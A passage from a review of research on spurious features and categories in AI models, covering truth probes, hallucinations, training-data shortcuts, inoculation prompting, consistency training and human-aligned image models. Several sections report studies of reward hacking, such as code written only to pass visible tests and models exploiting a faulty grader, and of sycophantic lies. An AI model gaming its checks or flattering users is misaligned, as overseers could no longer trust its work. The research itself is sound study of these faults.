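Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test this. They compared CCS, principal component analysis, several kinds of prompting and a probe trained on an easy task with known answers (whether one number is larger than another). Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute and which earlier work had found to be about as accurate. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt and labels the examples again.

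For the first dataset, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each school maths problem and asked Llama 3.1 8B which was more correct. They then added a distraction to one solution in each pair, chosen at random so that the distraction was unrelated to which solution was correct.

| Distraction | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
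| Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points for most methods |
| Written in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points for most methods |

The order makes sense if agreement with the professor is the most salient of the three to the model. Canavan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they had no separate measure of salience.

In the other tests, the competing feature was already in the data. One dataset contained political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. The statements also leaned left or right, independently of their ratings. Every method mostly found the leaning when the prompt asked about it, and all but one kind of method still matched the leaning better than the facts when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. With online comments, even when the prompt asked only whether a comment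 was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

The methods' answers followed the politics, which a lack of knowledge would not explain. A model of this size may not know whether a politician's claim about, say, tax revenue is correct, so low accuracy would not be surprising. But that would make the answers close to random.

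The exception on the political statements was an ensemble of principal components. The researchers combined up to 256 components rather than using only the strongest, in the hope that the right feature would be among them. They weighted each component either by how well it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy number task. This made the results more robust to some distractions, but not reliably, and at least one ensemble did worse than other methods on ordinary maths solutions. Combining the CCS loss with easy labelled examples in a single probe was also unreliable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed an earlier safeguard, which sorts the activity into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from its members. It brought no appreciable gain in the test with the professor.

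Easy labels helped most when the unlabelled data were imbalanced. The task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the sequences in the training data were safe. The probe trained on the number task didn't use those data, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached an AUC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, where no other method exceeded 0.75, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

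The methods also failed to show when a question had no correct answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political opinion, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the solutions, which would be 50% if scores for both kinds of statement were equally spread. This share was below 60% for every method that worked without labels for the task, so scores for opinions varied almost as much as scores for solutions.

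### Confident mistakes from surnames

Even a perfect search would only reveal what the model represents as true, and a spurious feature can make that representation wrong. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied spurious features as a source of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

Researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise the attribute was random. They then tested methods for detecting hallucinations, including measures of the model's uncertainty and linear probes of its activity. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when ρ was 0.9.

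If ρ is 0.9, the surname gives the right city at least 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated model should be about 90% confident in that city for a person it has never read about. Up to one in ten of these answers will be false. The model has the same evidence and the same confidence whether its answer is true or false, so nothing inside it distinguishes the false answers from the true ones.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified type of model. If the model generalizes well, it will assign high confidence wherever the association is strong, including in cases absent from its training data. A model that only memorized its training examples would avoid this, but it would be useless for new cases.

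Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose, and the models became worse at recalling facts about familiar people. Models with a billion weights did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

For real models, the researchers estimated how strong an association was from how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Where the overlap was greater, GPT-5 and three other models were more confident and answered more consistently. In the two smaller models, whose internal activity the researchers could examine, most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because names that often appear together may differ in other ways, such as how familiar they are.

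### A missing category or a missed one

A search for truth inside a model can fail because the model has no clean category of truth, or because the search finds a different category instead. A probe trained on correct answers can help distinguish these cases. In the experiments with "Banana" and Alice, such probes still worked well, so the model's activity contained the right answers and the search had missed them.

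Language models can develop a category of truth because distinguishing truth from falsehood can help them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed in a very small transformer that this can happen when true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts, and only much later separated true statements from false ones. A category learned this way could be imperfect, since the model would group a popular misconception with true statements if it usually appeared among them.

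Papers disagree about how general the category of truth is in large models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked for answers to questions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two classes, true and false, generalized poorly to other data, while probes with more classes did substantially better. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the truth direction is reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and fails when the model has to compute intermediate results to judge a statement. If so, the failures in those cases come from the model's category of truth rather than from the method used to find it.

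Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and specialized truth directions in the same models. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes did little better than chance (AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data worked on all of them, including the sycophantic lies, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed.

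However, the model may make little use of the general direction. Pushing the model's activity along the specialized directions made it favour correct answers more, while pushing it along the general one made its answers slightly worse. The extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot also seems to affect how well probes generalize. In Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it.

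Sycophantic lies resemble the case of the diamond, because the user's belief differs from what the model had worked out. Ying and colleagues could train a probe to detect these lies because they had the model's original answers to compare. For a question that nobody can check, there are no correct answers to train a comparison probe on, and a probe trained on easier questions might be a human simulator. It would then be hard to tell whether the model lacked the category or the search had missed it.

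## Language models that tie behaviour to the form of a question

A language model can reject a true statement because of how a question is phrased, even when it can produce the right answer. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to fine-tuning, in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on a mixture of datasets, or "chunks". Each chunk is meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting users' mistakes. The examples in a chunk often share incidental features of wording or layout, and the model can learn to treat those features as the signal for the behaviour.

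The shortcuts that researchers planted in text classifiers, such as capital letters, led to a wrong label, whereas a shortcut in these language models triggers a whole way of responding when it shouldn't. The correct boundary is also harder to state, because a dataset of refusals shows that a model should sometimes refuse but rarely shows which requests it should still answer.

### Two hundred and fifty questions about inventions

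Murray and colleagues could trace such faults in Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because its developers released all their training data. One dataset has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users. About 250 of these are questions about when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers point out the error. A model could fit these examples equally well by rejecting only false claims about inventors or by rejecting any claim about an inventor in a question of this form. Tülu 3 learned something close to the second rule. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he had not invented it.

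To test the cause, they trained new models with different numbers of these questions, and with different numbers of similar questions about true inventions, answered helpfully. The models denied fewer true facts when trained with fewer of the first kind or more of the second. In every case they still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as intended. Leaving out the rest of the dataset also reduced the wrong denials, which suggests that a general tendency to contradict users had contributed.

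A small part of the training data can have a wide effect on a model's behaviour. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts train Tülu 3 to answer that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes gives the same answer about other companies' models.

Some of these links lower test scores. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. About 65% of the answers in that dataset use SymPy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to SymPy, so it makes up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. Later reinforcement learning on maths had not removed this behaviour.

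### Searching for faults nobody suspects

Developers usually discover such behaviour only after release, from users. Murray and colleagues built a program, SURF, that searches for it beforehand. Someone describes a type of fault in words, such as contradicting a user who is right, and the program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick up to five short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian", from a large collection drawn from Tülu 3's training data.
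2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
3. Put each prompt to the model under test, and have another model score the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, and make their descriptions more likely to come up in the next round.

The weight of a description, a, is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it:

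w(a) = Σ sⱼ.

If the description "asks for a yes or no" helped produce two kept prompts, with scores of 90 and 70, its weight is the sum of those scores, 160. A description that helped produce only one kept prompt, with a score of 80, is half as likely to be chosen.

The researchers took the best 75 prompts from each search and counted how many triggered the fault. For unwarranted contradictions, the share was 85% for Tülu 3, 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search finds faults in leading models of late 2025, not how often users encounter them. The faults were repeatable. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many answers to each, the failure rate stayed in the tens of percent for most types of fault.

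They also asked Haiku about one sum in 60 different ways, 20 times each. Small changes reversed its answer.

| Question | Answers that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Can 2+5=7? | 0% |

They found no clear rule of grammar or layout behind the differences.

A second program, TURF, traces a faulty answer back to the training data. It identifies what is wrong with the answer, finds the 1,000 closest matches among descriptions of the training answers, and counts which features the corresponding prompts share. Tülu 3, for example, tends to write unrequested code when a prompt uses very formal language. Of the 1,000 matches for "provides extensive code examples", 831 had prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data,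 and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. These counts establish only a correlation. The researchers confirmed the cause in only a few cases, including the invention questions, by retraining.

Added context weakened the link. Tülu 3 denied fewer true facts when other exchanges preceded an invention question, whether those exchanges contained helpful answers, unrelated material or even further denials. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the format only for standalone questions. Claude's published system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, also greatly reduced the failures found in Claude models but did not eliminate them. Testing with bare questions may therefore overstate the problem in finished products, and researchers may miss it if they test with long prompts.

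### Sentence patterns that stand in for subjects

The signal can be more abstract than a phrase. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as "adverb, verb, name, verb". If most geography questions in the training data follow one template, a model might treat that template as a sign that a question is about geography.

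They built a dataset in which this was true by design. They took pairs such as Paris and France from facts in Wikipedia, sorted them by type of fact (country, genre, occupation and so on), and gave each type its own template, worded so that the subject could not be guessed from it. A country, for instance, appeared in a sentence saying that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2, on 21,606 such sentences, then tested whether the models could complete the pairs when the sentence changed. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

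| Wording of the test sentence | Accuracy, usual template | Accuracy, template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Reversing the meaning of the sentence made almost no difference, but using a template from another subject cut accuracy by more than half, even though both sentences stated only that two things were connected. The drop was no smaller in larger models. With the training wording, it was 0.51 for the model with 1 billion weights and 0.54 for the one with 13 billion.

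In the last row, random words in the right grammatical order preserved the template, but accuracy collapsed, so the template alone did not trigger the answer. Shaib and colleagues open their paper with a more striking example, in which a model answers the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", but this was not typical of their controlled experiment.

Whether ordinary training produces the same fault is less certain. The researchers tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection that phrases each task with a fixed set of templates. They replaced words with synonyms in the templates for judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. A template counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on the others, and GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36. Part of this gap is built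 into the definition of familiar, since a synonym for a wording that failed will probably fail too. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on FlanV2, so the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

A model's reliance on surface patterns can also appear and disappear before any fine-tuning. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave partly trained models a few sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was 8. A model that continued the pattern would answer 4. OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common benchmarks remained stable. The researchers suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data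 can determine which one dominates.

### Economics lessons that change other opinions

A model can also learn a category that is too broad, like a child who calls every four-legged animal a dog. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026) wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each in dry academic prose, once from a right-leaning viewpoint and once from a left-leaning one. The answers were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked both copies about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans. A language model rated the copies' answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning further left.

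| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Practical business questions, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Practical business questions, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice stressing structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |

Models from three other companies rated the answers almost identically, and answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The shift also appeared in literal uses of "left" and "right". When asked to choose between directions, such as left or right at a fork, the original model picked the right-hand option 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54% and the left-trained model 42%. Choices between east and west did not change, so this effect may be a shallow association between words.

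The right-leaning answers fit both "an economist who trusts markets" and "a person on the political right", and the model seems to have learned something closer to the second. That may be a reasonable guess about who would write such answers, since people's opinions on different subjects are correlated. But a company that wanted only a certain style of economic advice would also get right-leaning opinions on other subjects.

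Style alone can make a model's answers more credulous. The researchers wrote two sets of accurate answers about food safety with the same content, one in a plain style and one in the voice of a wellness magazine. The plain set changed the credulity of the model's answers about health by −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the magazine set changed it by +0.48.

The political models also became more extreme when the researchers asked leading questions. On prompts designed to draw out far-left views, an extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.37 in the left-trained model. On prompts for far-right views, it rose from 0.09 to 0.28 in the right-trained model. But the right-trained model also reached 0.31 on the far-left prompts, which suggests that fine-tuning made it somewhat more prone to extreme answers in general.

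Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, produced most of the shift within economics but much less of it elsewhere. This test therefore takes little compute but only partly predicts what fine-tuning will do. When the fine-tuning data included an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political and social categories, while the right-trained model differed in only two. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09. Graham and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism. Because they chose the subjects by hand, they would also miss shifts they did not think to look for.

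### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

If developers know about a shortcut but can't remove it from the data, they can try a surprising remedy, which is to tell the model to use it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on restaurant reviews, each with a rating from 0 to 4 for how positive it was. They selected the training data so that every review mentioning the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The method then works as follows:

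1. Add a sentence to every training prompt that states the shortcut, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
2. Fine-tune the model, here Llama 3 8B Instruct, to give the ratings in the data.
3. Remove the sentence, and use the model with an ordinary prompt.

For the test, the researchers reversed the association, so that reviews mentioning ambiance had lower ratings and a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. The best of their six inoculation prompts restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst did substantially better than a common alternative, leaving training unchanged and adding a corrective instruction only at test time. A sentence about an irrelevant category, shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and use.

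The proposed reason is that training changes a model only as far as its answers differ from the data. If the prompt already makes the model favour reviews that mention ambiance, there is little left to learn about ambiance. Write T* for the strength of the shortcut in the data and T_s for its strength in the untrained model's answers when the prompt names it. Then, roughly,

change in the model's reliance under an ordinary prompt = k(T* − T_s),

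where k is the share of the learned change that carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. Suppose that reviews with ambiance score 2 points higher in the data, and that the untrained model gives them an extra 0.2 points. Ordinary training raises this bonus by 1.8, to 2. If naming the shortcut already produces a bonus of 1.7, and k is 1, training adds only 0.3, for a final bonus of 0.5.

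The formula predicts that the prompts that bring out the shortcut most strongly beforehand will protect best. The correlation between a prompt's strength beforehand and its protection was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests, on sycophancy, toxic replies and code written only to pass the visible checks. The wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. The method can also suppress useful traits. When the researchers inoculated a model against playfulness, it failed to learn the empathy they wanted, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

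### Prompts that bring the habit back

Inoculation may attach a habit to a particular kind of prompt rather than remove it. The original study showed a sign of this, since the inoculated model relied more on ambiance when instructed to in the test prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies that strengthen this criticism. In one, Riché and Warncke found that training with a fixed prompt can tie any trait to that prompt, including a wanted one. In the other, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts only superficially similar to the inoculation prompt could bring the unwanted behaviour back. Even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" can trigger it if the model was trained with the opposite prompt.

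Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

Like the inoculation prompt, the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts little pressure on the second to learn it. But the developers delete the first adapter, so no user can type something that resembles it.

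In one test, the training data contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming generally harmful. The researchers tried several families of prompts that should have been harmless, including negations of the inoculation prompt and sentences that only shared a keyword with it. They collected 1,920 answers for each evaluation. Across three such set-ups, inoculation prompting left many strong triggers, while the basic adapter added none. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new ones, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

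Adapters also work for abilities that no prompt can bring out. In another test, the training answers were in French, enciphered with a cipher that the model could not use when instructed to. Ordinary training began to teach the model the cipher, and the quality of the deciphered answers rose from nearly 0 with 5,000 examples to above 0.20 with 50,000. With an adapter for the cipher attached, the model learned to write plain French, although the training data contained none, and did not reliably learn the cipher.

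The basic adapter suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. A version that adjusts the strength of both adapters during training retained more of the wanted trait but left some visible triggers. The adapters gave the best combinations of wanted and unwanted traits on average across nine set-ups, but the margins of error were too wide to show how much better they were. The method also requires examples of the unwanted trait, so it can only be used when that trait is already known.

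### Protecting the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why some habits appear only under the prompt used in training while others spread to other prompts. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default should therefore change this persona and affect behaviour under every prompt, while training under an unusual prompt should have a more local effect.

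They fine-tuned 120 models, combining two base models, four habits and 15 system prompts. For each they measured

narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Prompts that moved it further led to narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether this shift caused the narrowness, they first trained a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. They then used that prompt to teach reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). The narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1, so the habit appeared with or without the prompt.

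This suggested a safeguard, persona-preserving regularization. During training, the model pays a penalty whenever its answers under the default prompt drift from those of the original model:

task error + w × drift under the default prompt,

where w is the weight of the penalty. In one experiment, the researchers used examples of reward hacking to train Qwen3-4B under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. With the penalty, the figures were 74.2% and 10.7%. The penalty kept the habit from spreading but did not remove it, and a habit tied to one prompt is exactly what critics of inoculation object to.

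Reinforcement learning gave a better result. The researchers trained the same model on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted any test the model wrote for itself. They then measured cheating and accuracy under four prompts, one of which forbade cheating.

| Training | Cheating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
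| With inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| With a penalty on all drift | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

This time the penalty prevented cheating even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can only reward a trick after the model has tried it, and the penalty makes such attempts rare. Training on examples shows the model the trick directly. The restaurant reviews are training examples of this kind, so the penalty would probably confine the ambiance shortcut to the training prompt without removing it, but nobody has tested this.

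### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or across several attempts at the same prompt. It doesn't require a description of the unwanted habit. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of the method on models with deliberately planted faults, including the ambiance shortcut in the same restaurant reviews.

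Five versions have the model label new examples itself, for instance by choosing the most confident of three answers, and then train it on those labels. For the reviews, this reduced the model's reliance on ambiance in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance, and the average change was less than four percentage points. The other two versions compare a prompt that contains a misleading cue with a clean one. Training the model to give the same answer to both reduced errors from the shortcut by an average of 13.2 points and helped in 70% of 20 runs. Training it to have similar internal activity on both increased errors by 9.5 points and helped in only 30% of runs. With so few runs, neither result differs reliably from chance.

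The same methods had clear effects on other faults. Matching internal activity reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 points, but raised sycophancy by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between attempts and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. The reward hacking took many forms, while the sycophantic models praised users in much the same way every time.

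The ambiance shortcut can be just as stable. If a model rates a bad meal in a beautiful room highly on every attempt, its answers agree perfectly, and the labels it produces for its own training contain the same mistake.

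## Image models trained to sort objects as people do

Researchers can compare a model's categories with people's and retrain the model where they differ, whereas consistency training compares a model's answers with one another. In November 2025, Google DeepMind and its collaborators published a way to bring image models' categories closer to people's, based on a test from cognitive science.

### Which picture does not belong

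In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Nobody has to name a category or define similarity. Rejecting one picture also means pairing the other two, so researchers can work out from many such choices which things people group together.

Researchers can give an image model the same task. They measure the similarity of each pair among the three pictures by the dot product of the model's representations, Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the model's odd one out.

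Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most image models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

A model can make this choice even if it represents the kind of animal accurately. Suppose one unit has an activity of 3 when the background is sandy, as it is for the fox and the starfish, and another has an activity of 1 when the animal is a mammal. The fox is then (3, 1), the starfish (3, 0) and the cat (0, 1). The table shows the effect of swapping the two activity levels.

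| Pair | Similarity, background stronger | Similarity, mammal stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 9 | 1 |
| Fox and cat | 1 | 9 |
| Starfish and cat | 0 | 0 |
| Odd one out | Cat | Starfish |

A probe could read both features in either case. Only their strength differs, so this is representation bias.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the properties behind such choices. They used 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection, and simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. They then searched for a short list of properties that would predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Raters who did not know which list a property came from judged whether it concerned meaning, such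 as being food, or appearance, such as being round. The human properties mostly concerned meaning, while the network's mostly concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captions.

Even properties that seemed to match could differ. One of the network's properties looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. This may be because photographs of animals often include cages, which would make mesh a spurious feature, but the study does not establish the cause.

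### A teacher fitted to human judgements

THINGS contains millions of judgements but few pictures. According to Lampinen and Greff, powerful image models trained directly on it overfit and forget much of what they could do before. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, avoid this with a method called AligNet, which has three steps:

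1. Fit a teacher to the human judgements. The teacher is SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its own weights stay fixed, and training adds only a matrix W and a list of numbers b, which turn each representation x into x′ = Wx + b. This can strengthen some features and weaken others. A penalty keeps W close to a uniform rescaling, so that pictures that were close neighbours remain so.
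2. Use the teacher to label many more triplets. The researchers sorted over a million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to choose each pair.
3. Retrain other models, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. Another penalty keeps their weights close to the original ones.

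Apart from a scaling factor, the probability of pairing pictures a and b is

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃)].

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The student's error is

Σ P_teacher log(P_teacher / P_student),

added up over the three pairs, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Probabilities carry more information than a bare choice, because a student can learn from them that a case is debatable. The teacher itself learned from estimates of how divided people were about each triplet.

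SigLIP agreed with people on 44.2% of the THINGS triplets before the first step and 61.7% afterwards. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the practical maximum is about 66.7% because people often disagree with one another.

### Agreement with people and performance on other tasks

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. The collection, called Levels, has three kinds of triplet.

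| Pictures in the triplet | Models before | Models after | One person with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on sets of three pictures from different categories, where a model has to judge, for instance, whether a dog is more like a fish or a chair. Some scores are higher than people's agreement with one another, which can happen even if the models don't represent human categories better than people do. If 70% of people give a certain answer, a model that always gives it will nearly always match the majority, while a randomly chosen person will match it only about 70% of the time.

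The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On pictures from different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to around 0.5. Agreement also improved on older datasets in which people had rated similarity or arranged pictures on a screen, so the improvement was not limited to one kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025 that handles both text and images, did about as well on Levels as the better image models had before retraining, and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

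In one of the original models, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, which had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizard representations were closer to those of other animals. This should help a model learn the category "animal" from a single picture of a lizard. In tests with one labelled picture per class, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One model's accuracy on a dataset of pets rose 2.7-fold.

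Retraining also helped under distribution shift. Every model improved on all four benchmarks in which the training and test pictures of a category come from different subgroups, as when a model is trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that these gains are comparable to those of methods designed for robustness.

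These results are good evidence that human judgements contain information that ordinary training misses. But the right answers in these benchmarks are human categories, so a model whose categories are closer to people's has an advantage. The benchmarks do not show whether such a model would be better at finding a distinction that people have overlooked. They also do not isolate a planted shortcut, as Waterbirds does.

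### Checking confusions against a human hierarchy

People have recorded many of their categories in hierarchies, such as dictionaries of related words and classifications of diseases. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) uses these hierarchies to judge a model's mistakes. The method assumes that a model confuses things it has learned to treat as similar. A model that has learned the human categories may divide its confidence between oak and maple, but its total confidence that the image shows a tree should be high.

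Their method adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the members of each group, then measures how much uncertainty disappears. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ v log v,

where the v are the probabilities. It is zero when the model is certain. The abstraction match is the entropy over individual classes minus the entropy over groups, averaged over many pictures.

Suppose a model gives its top three classes 60%, 20% and 20% for each of three pictures.

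| Classes, in order | Groups | Entropy, classes | Entropy, groups | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, pine | Trees 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| Elephant, mushroom, bus | Three separate groups | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

Boggust and colleagues tested a small classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 classes. The classifier was confident of a single class, or at least a single group of classes, in nearly half of all its decisions but in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it divided its confidence among at least four unrelated concepts. It had learned some of the groupings that people use well. When it was unsure whether a picture showed a baby, boy, girl, man or woman, combining those classes into "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

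Some mismatches came from the hierarchy itself. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in each group, so its designers split vehicles into two arbitrary groups. The hierarchy also separates sharks from whales based on biological differences that are hard to see in an image 32 pixels wide. A model that groups them together may have learned the best category its data allowed. Boggust and colleagues suggest giving the model better images or, if only appearance matters, changing the hierarchy.

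The method depends on the model being unsure. A bird classifier that relies on the background and gives its answers high confidence produces few confusions to examine. When the background matches the bird, its answer looks perfectly aligned with the hierarchy.

### Category boundaries and typical members

Human categories also have an internal structure. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models share this structure, using classic psychological experiments from the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is.

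The researchers grouped the items by their representations in more than 40 language models, then compared the groups with the human categories. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models 100 times its size.

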